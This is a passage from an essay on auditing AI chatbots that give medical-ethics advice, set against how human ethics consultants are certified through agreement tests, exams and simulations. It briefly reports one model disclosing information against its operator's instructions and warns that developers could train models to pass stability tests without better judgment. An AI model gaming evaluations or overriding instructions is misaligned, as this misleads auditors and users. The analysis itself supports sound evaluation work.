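Much of the disagreement came from Llama, which answered yes 17% of the time, while the other models ranged from 39% to 44%. In 13 of the 19 dilemmas that split 4–1, Llama gave the minority answer. The reported splits imply that the other four models agreed with one another in 86% to 88% of comparisons, for a kappa of roughly 0.71 to 0.76. Llama also gave the same answer every time a dilemma was repeated, so an audit of consistency alone would have ranked it joint first.

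These figures describe 2025 models under artificial conditions. The median scenario was 18 words long, and no trained clinical ethicist helped write or review the set. The set also had no reference answers, so the audit can't show whether a model that said yes more often gave better or worse advice.

The most serious limit is probably that the models had to answer yes or no. In the running case, a terminally ill patient wants her treatment stopped but has agreed to wait because her whole family objects. Asked whether the doctors should stop treatment today, one model might say yes and another no, although both would have suggested talking to her alone first. Two models might also both say no, one because she agreed to wait and the other because her family objects, and only one of these is an acceptable reason. Mitsuyama and colleagues found some evidence of this second problem when they compared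 the models' reasons in seven dilemmas where every model said no. In two of the seven, the main justifications differed materially.

### Agreement depends on the cases

In the Mayo Clinic study *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) compared three models with five physicians on 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. The physicians agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.77), and so did the models (0.73). But the models agreed much less with the physicians' majority answer. Kappa was 0.32 for ChatGPT-4o, 0.14 for Llama 3.1 and 0 for Gemini 1.5, which matched the majority in 22 of the 44 cases.

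In one case, a nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school and a teacher takes her to the emergency department. Gemini answered that the surgeon could go ahead with a non-urgent operation because it was in the girl's best interest. This left out her parents' consent, which the surgeon needs. The answer was wrong because it broke a settled norm, and it would still have been wrong if the physicians had made the same mistake.

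Mugu and colleagues then revised their prompts until the models matched the physicians in 38 to 40 of the 44 cases, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.82. But they measured the improvement on the same cases they had used to revise the prompts, so it may not carry over to new ones. The revised question about the girl also gave the models a strong hint by asking whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", which someone who had forgotten about the parents would not think to include.

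Physicians seem to agree far less in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two possible recommendations, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.244). In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation.

The difference between 0.77 and 0.244 probably has more to do with the cases than with the physicians. Chandak and colleagues designed every dilemma so that both recommendations were medically reasonable and each sacrificed some value, such as the patient's autonomy or the avoidance of harm. Physician reviewers rejected 60 of the 110 candidate dilemmas. The law settles some of Mugu and colleagues' cases, like the one about the girl's elbow. An auditor could make a chatbot appear to agree with doctors largely by choosing the right cases, so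 a kappa means little unless readers know which cases were used.

Chandak and colleagues also asked each of 12 models ten times for a recommendation on each dilemma, this time with the temperature at 1.0 to allow for randomness. The median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas. The models were about as consistent on dilemmas that divided the physicians as on the rest. Their written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides. Patients who brought the same dilemma to one of these models would thus read a fairly balanced discussion, followed by a recommendation that hardly varied between them.

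### Why agreement doesn't make advice right

In the Mayo Clinic results, the physicians mostly agreed with one another, and so did the models, but the two groups often gave opposite answers. Whenever that happened on a question with one right answer, at least one group had mostly agreed on a wrong one.

Agreement is better evidence when advisers reach their views independently. A second physician who has only read the first one's note, without examining the patient, adds little to the first one's opinion. AI models are trained on much of the same text with similar methods, so agreement among five models may be much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent advisers.

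Disagreement isn't proof of error either. Doctors diagnosed Vincent Lambert, a Frenchman, as being in a vegetative state. His family and the health professionals were each divided over whether to withdraw artificial nutrition and hydration, and courts heard the case for years. People who disagree like this may know the same facts and reason equally well, but differ about the value of life without awareness. A standard based on a range of acceptable options allows for such differences, while a test of agreement counts them against the advisers.

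Consultants must also decide what to do when they know most colleagues would disagree with them. *Which opinion should a clinical ethicist give* describes three choices: give their own opinion, give the widely shared one, or give both and let the physician choose. Giving both seems closest to the facilitation model, if both opinions are acceptable. A test that accepts only yes or no could not score a response that gives both.

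The case for allowing disagreement is stronger for AI advisers than for human ones, because a single model advises so many people. Suppose 25 physicians split 13 to 12 on a dilemma. Patients who ask different physicians will hear different advice, and anyone with doubts can get a second opinion. If the patients all ask the same model instead, nearly all of them will hear the same advice, which Chandak and colleagues call a monoculture at the point of care. They found about as much variety in values among the 12 models as among the physicians, but that variety helps only patients who ask more than one model.

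In the same study, four models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) were further from the physicians' pooled values than 95% of individual physicians were. Their choices implied a weight of 6% to 13% on autonomy, compared with 44% for the physicians. These percentages are sensitive to how the options were labeled. When other physicians relabeled which values each option served, only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four values. The models' distances from the physicians were more stable.

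Errors spread in the same way. A consultant who wrongly believes that the eldest child always decides for an incapacitated parent will misadvise families at one hospital until a colleague notices, while a model with the same fault will misadvise people wherever the question comes up. In Anthropic's sample, a fault that affected 1% of the requests for personal guidance would have led to about 600 bad answers. But a developer can correct the fault for everyone at once, which is not possible with consultants.

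### Stability when only the wording changes

Two advisers may reasonably disagree, but the same adviser shouldn't give different advice just because the wording changed. If the son writes "my mum" in one message and "my mother" in the next, nothing about her situation has changed. An auditor can require this consistency without taking a view on what the advice should be.

Recent models are fairly consistent, on average, when a case is reworded. Chandak and colleagues reworded the value-laden sentences in their vignettes and found that three models changed their recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same. Reversing the values raised this to 23%, so the models were not ignoring the text. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases, though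 ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

In a much larger test, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) had four models assign blame in 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Minor edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, no more than the roughly 8% that flipped when the models were given identical text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, flipped 24.3%.

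The format of the question mattered too. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, 23% of the verdicts changed. When they gave the models only the story, without asking for a verdict, 55% changed, and the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Part of this may be noise, because another model sorted the free-form answers into categories, and two people who sorted a sample agreed only moderately (kappa 0.57). But the drop in blame is large, and people who consult a chatbot rarely ask it to choose from a list of verdicts, so a model could blame the narrator much less often in ordinary use than in a benchmark.

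Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, report far greater instability. They tested nine models as agents that had to act, rather than as advisers, in three scripted scenarios. In one, a technical-support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes and ran each combination 100 times. At one level of stakes, paraphrasing alone changed the rate at which a model took the action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a spread of more than 50 points in at least one scenario.

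These results are compatible with the lower figures above. The 99-point figure is the worst case in a small set of scenarios, while the other studies report averages over many dilemmas, most of which are probably not close calls for the model. A model's answers can be steady on average and still depend almost entirely on wording in a few dilemmas. A good average doesn't help the people who face those dilemmas, so an auditor should report the worst cases as well.

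### Beyond repeating the same answer

Paraphrasing is only one of the four tests that Libert and colleagues propose for judging a model's coherence without a moral answer key:

- Stability: the rate of a given verdict stays the same across paraphrases.
- Monotonicity: as one kind of stake rises, such as the harm from a chemical spill, the rate moves in one direction or stays put.
- Decisiveness: repeated runs mostly give the same verdict. If p is the rate of one verdict, the score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the levels of stakes. It is 0 at 50% and 0.64 at 90%.
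- Pareto viability: when everyone affected prefers one option and those in charge permit it, the model chooses it.

Advisers can each be consistent and still disagree with one another. In one scenario, a customer asks a financial company's agent about its data policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the details, while Kimi K2.6 followed its instructions and gave only a link to the policy 85% to 90% of the time. Both scored about 0.8 out of 1 overall, among the highest scores for that scenario. Claude lost points for being too firm, because it kept disclosing details even after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online.

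It is less clear that moral advice should be decisive. Some researchers think a model should reflect the spread of reasonable opinion, so that if physicians split 55 to 45, its recommendations would split in about the same way. Libert and colleagues' formula would give that model a score of 0.01. Neither approach would serve the mother in the running case well, because her treatment shouldn't depend on a random draw, and she shouldn't get the same recommendation as every other patient whatever her values. An adviser could give her a stable answer and still leave the choice to her by explaining both acceptable options and asking what matters most to her.

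A model may also answer each question consistently but contradict itself across related ones. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked models to answer three related questions about a scenario from the standpoint of one school of ethics, such as utilitarianism. They translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. The three questions sometimes raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may have been reasonable responses to different questions. The method is promising, but the study tested only three small open models, so the 78% figure is weak evidence about the models most people use.

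Greater consistency may not improve the advice. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model on dilemmas from classic novels by having it write competing arguments, judge them and learn from the winners. Afterward, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But when it was given the same conflict from each side, it still favored the narrator in 44% of cases, almost the same as before. It also accepted users' framing of their problems slightly more often, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A developer who trained a model to pass a stability test could easily get a similar result.

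### Whether agreement tests transfer

Giving advisers the same case works at least as well for AI as for people, provided that the auditor uses agreement and stability for different purposes. The auditor should require advice to remain stable when a question is reworded. In the running case, the auditor could write the son's question in ten ways, ask each version several times, and check whether the advice varies more between versions than within them. The answers needn't match word for word, but one shouldn't tell him to respect his mother's decision while another helps him override it.

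The auditor should also ask the question from the point of view of the son's sister, who wants their mother to be able to stop. A chatbot that tells each sibling they are right fails, even if it answers consistently when the question is reworded. If the mother then withdraws her agreement to wait, the advice should change because a relevant fact has changed.

Advisers should be required to agree only where a settled norm decides the case, as with the girl's elbow. Elsewhere, disagreement among models, or between models and consultants, is an easy way to find dilemmas that a person should review. The reviewer would check whether each answer falls within the acceptable range and allow differences within it. The reviewer should also spot-check some dilemmas on which every model agrees, since the models may all have learned the same mistake.

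## Certifying competence by portfolio and examination

The dilemmas that agreement tests turn up need a competent reviewer. Hospitals face the same problem when they choose who may advise patients and families. When ASBH published the first edition of its core competencies in 1998, it opposed any formal credential for consultants. Twenty years later it supported one, the Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C), which depends mainly on a multiple-choice exam.

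### Why ASBH changed its mind

Anita Tarzian, who led the task force that revised the first edition, explained the early opposition to credentials in Medical Ethics Advisor's *ASBH task force develops revision to the core competencies*. The first edition's writers thought credentials would turn consultation into a profession and push out people who were already doing it. They thought a hospital might prefer someone with a PhD in ethics and no clinical background over a nurse with clinical experience, and that the field would lose some of its diversity. During the revision, around 2010, some people still argued that most consultants were volunteers with other jobs and only needed to be minimally competent.

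By then more hospitals had ethics services, and some state laws relied on them to keep certain decisions out of court. Tarzian said there was no real way to vet the people involved, who could do a lot of harm if they didn't know what they were doing. Tia Powell, who directed a bioethics center in the Bronx, pointed out that hospital staff who draw blood must document their training, work under supervision and have their work reviewed. She wanted the same for ethics consultants. Her comparison is a good argument for accountability, but it supports supervision and review at least as much as it supports an exam.

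An ASBH committee studied how other fields certify people whose work depends on communication, such as hospital chaplains. "You can't just give them a multiple choice test," Tarzian said. Those fields also looked at proxies such as practice hours and letters about the candidate's work and character.

Certified professionals have not displaced other ethics consultants so far, as some feared they would. According to Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program*, 779 people had earned the HEC-C by June 2023, under 3% of the more than 27,000 US consultants. The credential doesn't require a degree in ethics, but it could still push volunteers out if many hospitals required consultants to have it.

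### What a consultant should know and be able to do

Certifying competence requires a list of competencies. ASBH's draft of the third edition sorts them into knowledge, skills and personal attributes, and divides the skills into three groups.

| Competencies | What they include | Example from the running case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Moral reasoning, common ethical issues, health law, professional codes, health care systems, basic clinical facts, the hospital and its policies, the beliefs of local patients and staff | Knowing that the patient may refuse treatment, and what the hospital requires before staff withdraw it |
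| Assessment and analysis skills | Gathering facts, defining the ethics question, justifying a range of acceptable options, recognizing one's own moral views | Seeing that the question is whether her agreement to wait is really hers |
| Process skills | Deciding whom to involve, running meetings, writing the consultation record | Getting everyone to agree on a date to revisit the decision |
| Interpersonal skills | Listening, drawing out people's moral views, representing them fairly, coping with suffering and strong emotion | Helping her say what she wants while her children are in the room |
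| Attributes | Integrity, compassion, courage, honesty, humility, prudence, curiosity, patience, trustworthiness | Telling the family something they don't want to hear |

ASBH distinguishes basic from advanced knowledge and skill. A consultant with basic skill in identifying options can list the acceptable ones, while one with advanced skill can also weigh them and give a justification for each. Everyone on a small team needs all the attributes and at least basic knowledge and skill in every area. For each area, at least one member must be advanced. A consultant who works alone must be advanced in every area.

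The chatbot that advises the son works alone, so ASBH's standard for solo consultants would require it to have advanced knowledge of the hospital's policies and of the communities the hospital serves. It can't have most of that knowledge unless someone provides it.

The attributes are the hardest item to assess, because a candidate can describe courage well in writing without being courageous. The first edition called them "character", and some scholars would prefer "virtue", but the drafters chose "attributes" because it seemed value-neutral.

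### The portfolio pilot

ASBH's first serious attempt to assess consultants was meant to examine their actual work. Under its 2013 plan, called quality attestation, candidates would submit a portfolio documenting their training and consultations, and those who passed would take an oral exam.

In *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants*, Fins, Kodish and colleagues (2016) reported on the first step. They evaluated 23 portfolios, found the method feasible, and got a reasonably wide distribution of scores. Scores must vary to separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, but careless or badly trained raters can also produce a wide distribution.

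This may have happened in the pilot. David Magnus, who ran a fellowship in clinical ethics at Stanford, wrote in *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation* that the pilot's evaluators had received inconsistent training. Experience with a separate tool for scoring consultation records suggested that better training makes raters agree more.

The task force nevertheless declared who had passed, because it needed to know whom to invite to the oral exam. Magnus thought this was perhaps a mistake. People who have been told they failed are unlikely to volunteer for a second exam, but the researchers needed them most. If candidates with weak portfolios also did badly in the oral exam, that would be evidence that both methods measure competence. If they did well, the portfolios might have measured something else, such as skill at assembling a portfolio. An oral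 exam taken only by those who passed can't distinguish these possibilities.

An AI auditor could easily repeat this mistake by running a cheap test first and giving the expensive one only to models that pass. Nobody would then learn whether the cheap test rejects good advisers. The auditor can avoid this more easily than ASBH, because it can give the second test to models that failed the first, while people who failed might refuse to take it.

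### How the HEC-C works

The credential ASBH eventually supported included neither a portfolio nor an oral exam. ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020) describes the version of the exam given in May 2021, and some details may have changed since.

A certification commission, formed in 2017 as a largely autonomous part of ASBH, began with a job analysis. It used interviews, surveys, observation and group discussions to find out what consultants do and what they need to know. The results became an outline of four areas, plus 63 topics of background knowledge. Every exam question must connect to a task and a topic in the outline.

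| Area | Share of exam | Sample task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | 32% | Identify the central ethics question |
| Analysis | 28% | Identify acceptable options and their consequences |
| Process | 27% | Facilitate a formal meeting |
| Evaluation and quality improvement | 13% | Look for patterns in repeated consultations |

To sit the exam, a candidate needed a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years, an average of about two hours a week. The commission audited a random sample of applications, asking for a transcript and checking the hours with a supervisor or colleague. Candidates had three hours to answer 110 multiple-choice questions, ten of them unscored trials. Those who failed could retake the exam as often as they liked.

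The commission set the passing score with a modified Angoff method, which works as follows:

1. Experts read each question and estimate the probability that a minimally competent candidate would answer it correctly.
2. The commission averages these estimates and multiplies by the number of questions.
3. It adjusts the result for measurement error.

Suppose the experts' estimates average 0.72 over 100 scored questions. A minimally competent candidate should then get about 72 right, and the passing score will be close to that. A statistical procedure called equating adjusts for differences in difficulty between versions of the exam, and candidates receive a converted score, with 500 as the passing mark. The standard is fixed, so everyone can pass if everyone is good enough, but its quality depends on how well the experts understand minimal competence.

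*Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* reports that, early on, the commission received 225 applications and certified 209 people. The first applicants were probably confident and experienced, so the high success rate doesn't necessarily mean the exam is easy. Certification lasts five years.

### A nearly identical credential

In August 2026, Ellen Fox, a physician and consultant who holds the HEC-C, described finding another credential, the HCEC-C, which she first took for a typo. The HCEC-C, or Certified Health Care Ethics Consultant, comes from the American Institute of Health Care Professionals (AIHCP), a private provider of continuing education. Fox's *One Letter Apart* compares what the organizations behind the two credentials say publicly about their requirements.

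The National Commission for Certifying Agencies, an outside body that sets standards for certification programs, accredits the HEC-C. Fox found no independent accreditation for the HCEC-C, no job analysis and no formally set passing score. Its candidates qualify mainly by completing AIHCP's own courses, and the only assessments Fox could find were the open-book exams in those courses. They need no practice hours for initial certification and can renew through continuing education alone, whereas every route to renewing the HEC-C requires practice hours, another exam, or both.

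Few people seem to hold the HCEC-C. Fox found one person in its public directory and 1,010 in the HEC-C's. Holders choose whether to appear in AIHCP's directory, so the true number may be higher, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. Still, a patient who saw either set of initials on a badge could not tell what the holder had done to earn them. Consultants need no license, so in practice employers decide which credentials count.

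Separating teaching from testing may be the most useful item in Fox's comparison. An organization that sells a course and then tests people on it has a reason to pass them, and its test may show only that they remember the course. An AI company that trains a model on ethics questions and then reports its score on similar ones has much the same problems.

### What the exam doesn't test

A job analysis shows that an exam covers the right subjects, but not that people with higher scores give better advice. About a quarter of the HEC-C questions concern process, but multiple-choice questions can only test whether a candidate knows what a consultant should do. A candidate may know to invite a patient to speak when the patient's daughter keeps answering for her. Doing so without humiliating the daughter takes practice, and the exam doesn't test whether the candidate can do it.

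Horner, Childress and colleagues took part in the program's first round and assessed the program after its first year in *What the HEC-C?* (2020). One of them, Fantus, said in *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* that the credential does not reflect how much hands-on experience someone has with difficult cases, or their skill in mediating conflict. The required 400 hours help a little, but someone can spend them doing consultations badly, and a supervisor who confirms the hours hasn't necessarily judged the work.

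ASBH's claims for the credential vary. *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*, its web page for candidates, describes the HEC-C as endorsing knowledge of key concepts and "affirming basic competence". The handbook goes further, presenting it as recognition of experience and acquired skill. The web page's description fits the exam better, but it implies that the credential can't by itself show that someone is ready to work alone, since a solo consultant needs advanced competence in every area.

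A national exam also can't test knowledge of one hospital's policies, and its content goes out of date. The handbook lists informal "curbside" advice among the tasks a consultant should be able to perform, but under the later draft of the competencies, consultants should generally decline such requests. An exam written from the old outline could give credit for an answer the later draft discourages.

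### How AI systems do on ethics exams

AI systems do well by the standards of student exams. In *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios*, Desai, Gorsky and Zelenski (2026) gave two models 200 multiple-choice questions on ethics, law and communication. Of these, 130 came from question banks for medical students and 70 from a bank for orthopedic surgery residents. GPT-4o answered 140 correctly (70%) and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 180 (90%). Human users of the question banks averaged 71%.

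The comparison with humans is rough because the companies behind the question banks don't explain how they calculate their averages, and people may use the banks while they are still learning. Both models are fairly old, and newer ones would probably do better. But it seems safe to conclude that a chatbot can match or beat a typical trainee at this kind of question.

A sample question in the paper, from the makers of the US medical licensing exam, describes a man with end-stage pancreatic cancer who will die within hours without a ventilator. His wife reports that he recently said he would never want one, although they never completed the paperwork. His daughter insists on it. The candidate chooses from five actions, including starting the ventilator, seeking a court order and giving only palliative care. The last is presumably correct, because what he told his wife is the best evidence of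 his wishes. The candidate has to recognize that this fact matters, but in a hospital someone would first have had to think of asking the wife.

Desai and colleagues asked each question at least three times in fresh sessions and scored the majority answer. GPT-4o changed its answer between identical trials on 30 questions, and Claude did so on 19. GPT-4o needed seven trials to reach a majority on one question. A person who consults a chatbot usually asks once, so the majority score doesn't reflect the risk that the one answer they get will differ from the majority answer.

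The explanations changed too. In one question, an unconscious patient with dangerously low blood pressure is receiving a transfusion, and his wife, who is his next of kin, asks the staff to stop for religious reasons. In one session Claude recommended continuing until he was stable, because nothing in writing established his wishes. In another it said that continuing would violate his autonomy, because his wishes were known through his wife. Either argument would look reasonable in a consultation record, but an examiner who saw both from one candidate would wonder whether the candidate held either view.

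When the models were wrong, they usually picked the wrong answer that humans chose most often. GPT-4o did so in 37 of its 60 errors and Claude in 17 of its 20. With four wrong options, as in the sample question, chance would produce about one in four. The models may make these mistakes for the same reasons people do, or they may have learned them from people's writing. Either way, a human reviewer with the same training as the exam's usual candidates could easily miss them.

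### Knowing the principles and applying them

Multiple-choice questions are a limited test for models as well as for people, so *PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also includes open-ended cases. The benchmark is based on principlism, an approach to medical ethics that applies four principles to each decision: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and treating people justly. It has 2,182 multiple-choice "knowledge" questions from textbooks and 1,466 "practice" questions based on cases in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*.

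Each practice question has a rubric of three to eight points that a good answer should cover. Medical experts checked the rubrics against the journal's commentary on each case. An AI grader gives full, half or no credit for each point. In one case, discharging a patient and restraining him are both clinically valid, and answers get credit for identifying the conflict between principles and comparing the options. This scoring is much closer to the facilitation model than requiring a single correct answer would be.

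Of the 24 models tested, 20 scored lower on practice than on knowledge. Hong and colleagues conclude that models have ethical knowledge but difficulty applying it. OpenAI's o3, which had the best overall score, was an exception, scoring 74.4 on knowledge and 80.7 on practice.

The comparison between the two scores is weaker than it looks because they are on different scales. The knowledge score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, which guessing can raise, and the practice score is the percentage of rubric points earned, which depends on how demanding the rubrics are. More generous rubrics could close the gap without any change in the models. Hong and colleagues also tried to remove questions that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had already answered correctly, which may have lowered the knowledge scores of those two models, both of which did better on practice.

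It is more informative to compare models that have almost the same knowledge score:

| Model | Knowledge | Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.2 | 72.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0 | 66.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.8 | 53.5 |

These six models score within half a point of one another on knowledge but are about 20 points apart on practice. Across all 24 models, higher knowledge scores tend to go with higher practice scores, but someone choosing among these six by their multiple-choice results would learn almost nothing about how well they discuss a case.

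Further training can raise one score without raising the other. MedGemma-27B, a version of Google's Gemma3-27B adapted for medicine, scored 64.3 on practice, up from 40.1 for the original, while its knowledge score fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.4. A multiple-choice exam would have missed the improvement and could presumably miss an equally large decline.

The practice scores have their own weaknesses. Hong and colleagues checked the AI grader against three clinical experts on 480 answers, using the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between numerical scores in which 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.67 among the experts and 0.71 between the grader and the experts' average. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the grader is better than an expert, because an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating and so easier to agree with. Hong and colleagues acknowledge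 that the grader may score fluent writing as good reasoning. Even the practice scores are based on written answers about cases whose facts someone else has gathered.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Julia Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, distinguish two things that a good exam score might indicate. A model shows moral performance when it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence when it produces them based on morally relevant considerations.

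The difference matters most when a case changes. Suppose two chatbots both tell the son to respect his mother's decision, one because she has decision-making capacity and the other because that advice usually follows descriptions of dying patients. Both would get the same mark. If he then mentions that she has been confused since Tuesday and no longer recognizes her sister, the first should suggest reassessing her capacity, while the second may repeat its advice. This sense of competence is therefore closely related to the one used for consultants, because an adviser who responds to the right considerations is more likely to do well across cases.

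Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties in testing for moral competence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without reasoning that way. Asking for an explanation doesn't solve this, since models are trained on many explanations. In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude could produce a fluent explanation for either side of the transfusion question.

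Moral decisions also depend on many considerations whose importance varies with context, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. A two-week delay might matter little to a comfortable patient but a great deal to one in pain. An examiner who changes one detail of a case therefore can't always assume that the answer should stay the same, or that it should change. This makes it hard to write good test cases, though less so where a settled norm determines which details matter.

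The remaining difficulty is that one model serves people from very different moral traditions, so an answer key written for American medical students can't be the standard for all of them. The HEC-C largely avoids this problem by certifying people for one kind of work in one country's health system.

Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which are meant to expose imitation, with confirmatory tests, which are meant to find positive evidence of competence. An ordinary exam does little for either purpose, because its questions mostly appear only once and in a familiar form.

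### Why a pass means less for a model

It is reasonable to infer a human consultant's bedside skill from the knowledge they show on paper. Someone who has worked in a hospital for years and knows the rules on surrogates has probably also sat with frightened families, and the requirement of 400 practice hours makes this more likely. A model can learn the same rules from textbooks without ever having to draw out a reluctant patient. It may also have the skill, but its knowledge is much weaker evidence of that than a human's would be, as the spread in PrinciplismQA's practice scores suggests.

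A model may also have seen the questions during training. The HEC-C exam is secure, and candidates can't take notes out of the room, but textbooks and journal cases don't have that protection. Hong and colleagues could not fully check for overlap with training data, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose what they train on. The *AMA Journal of Ethics* is free online, so some models had probably been trained on the commentaries used to write the rubrics. A model can memorize the answers this way without anyone intending to cheat, and its developer may not know.

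Five-year certification would also far outlast most models. Desai and colleagues published their results in July 2026, when many users had already stopped using both models. Any certificate should name the exact model version and its settings, and expire when either changes.

A passing score can also hide a gap in one topic. Experts who use the Angoff method to set the score imagine a borderline human candidate, whose mistakes are probably scattered across topics. But a candidate who needs 72 correct answers could in principle miss every question about refusing treatment and still pass. Such a gap would be strange in a person, and colleagues would soon notice it. Models' abilities can be more uneven, so an exam for models should include some questions that a model must answer correctly every time, whatever its total score. A good first choice would be whether a family can overrule a patient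 who has capacity.

### Whether certification transfers

A written exam is a useful first check for AI systems because it costs almost nothing to run and a failure is informative. For example, a chatbot that can't identify who decides for an incapacitated patient shouldn't advise that patient's family. Passing should only qualify a model for a harder test. An auditor should use new, unpublished questions, repeat each one in separate sessions, and report how often a single answer is wrong as well as the majority score.

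The method used to develop the HEC-C transfers to AI better than the exam itself. An auditor could do a job analysis for AI moral advice, starting from the questions people ask. Anthropic's sample suggests that far more of these would be about relationships, work and money than about ventilators. The auditor could also adopt most of the criteria in Fox's comparison, including a published governing body and a justified passing score. The auditor should be independent of the company that trained the model. Otherwise, "passed a clinical ethics exam" could become as uninformative as an unfamiliar credential.

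Portfolios are harder to adapt. A company that chose its model's best conversations would learn only how good the best ones are. A random sample of real conversations would be much better evidence, but it raises privacy problems. The oral exam that ASBH planned as its second step looks more promising because an examiner can add a fact or challenge a reason partway through. It would still be an exam about cases, so the model would need a separate test of whether it can draw out facts that someone hasn't offered.

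## Testing skills in simulated cases

Medical schools have long used actors to test whether trainees can draw out what a patient hasn't said. Some ethics programs now test consultants the same way. This helps fill the main gap in the HEC-C, whose exam doesn't require candidates to hold a conversation. In *Ethicists Strive to Make Training for Consults More Consistent* (2022), Katherine Wasson of Loyola University Chicago recommends a scoring tool she helped create as a way to assess the skills that certification leaves out.

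### Turning competencies into visible actions

Most of ASBH's competencies are abilities, such as running a meeting, but a rater can only see what someone does. Wasson and colleagues therefore built the 2014 Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) tool around specific actions. They also drew on a US Department of Veterans Affairs self-assessment form that follows the same competencies. According to Loyola University Chicago's *Sample Demonstration of the ACES Tool*, the tool has 12 items. The public demonstration includes three, which together have seven parts. These three items are managing the meeting, gathering facts and preferences, and staying within the consultant's role.

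A trained rater using Loyola University Chicago's *Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) Scoring Rubric* watches a simulated consultation and marks each of the rubric's seven parts "done", "not done" or "done incorrectly". The table condenses four of those parts.

| Part | Done | Not done | Done incorrectly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain the purpose of the consultation | Tells everyone why they are there | Assumes they know | Gives an incomplete or wrong purpose, such as directing the patient's care a certain way |
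| Elicit the relevant facts | Asks the physician, the nurse, and the patient or surrogate to summarize | Asks none of them | Gets only some of the facts |
| Clarify when needed | Asks follow-up questions about people's views | Asks none | Follows up on only some of what matters |
| Correct mistaken expectations of the role | Explains that the consultant doesn't take sides | Lets "You'll back me up on this, right?" pass | Corrects the mistake only partly |

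"Done" means that the consultant took the step, not necessarily that they took it well. "Done incorrectly" is hard to interpret because it covers both incomplete work and mistakes, and an auditor would want to know which had happened. For example, a trainee could get this mark for asking the medical team about its values but forgetting to ask the patient, or for misstating the purpose of the meeting.

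The evidence on reliability is mostly indirect. The tool's designers based the rubric's wording on what they agreed on while scoring a consultant's performance. On the training website, users score four videos and see how their marks compare with the experts'. Wasson, Adams and colleagues, in *What Is the Minimal Competency for a Clinical Ethics Consult Simulation?*, set a pass mark for one of these videos, about an end-of-life case, using the same Angoff method as the HEC-C. The committee's estimates averaged 80%, or about 24.8 of the 31 parts. After seeing results from 31 pilot users, the committee set the pass mark at 24.

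That pass mark applies to the people rating the video, and Wasson and colleagues say its use in live training needs further study. Two raters could both pass and still agree on only 17 of the 31 parts, if each got a different seven wrong. Agreement would probably be higher than this in practice, because raters are likely to get the same difficult parts wrong. Still, to establish reliability, researchers would need pairs of trained raters to score the same consultants, and would need to report an agreement statistic such as kappa.

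Loyola University Chicago uses the tool in three levels of graduate courses, where trained raters give each student feedback on a simulated consultation. Other organizations use it too. On Loyola's *Ethics Consult Skills* page, Mark Repenshek of the hospital system Ascension praises the videos for letting his committee practice assessing a consultant "without feeling like they were judging their peers". Wasson has said that around 1,000 people have accessed the videos. Even if all of them were US consultants, they would make up less than 4% of the US total.

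### A family of paid actors

Washington State University and Kaiser Permanente's ethics department in Northern California run a year-long certificate program for members of hospital ethics committees. It ends with a simulated consultation, in which professional actors play relatives in a moral dispute and practicing physicians volunteer to play the attending physician. *Meeting our students where they are* (Pauley, Craig and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulation in detail.

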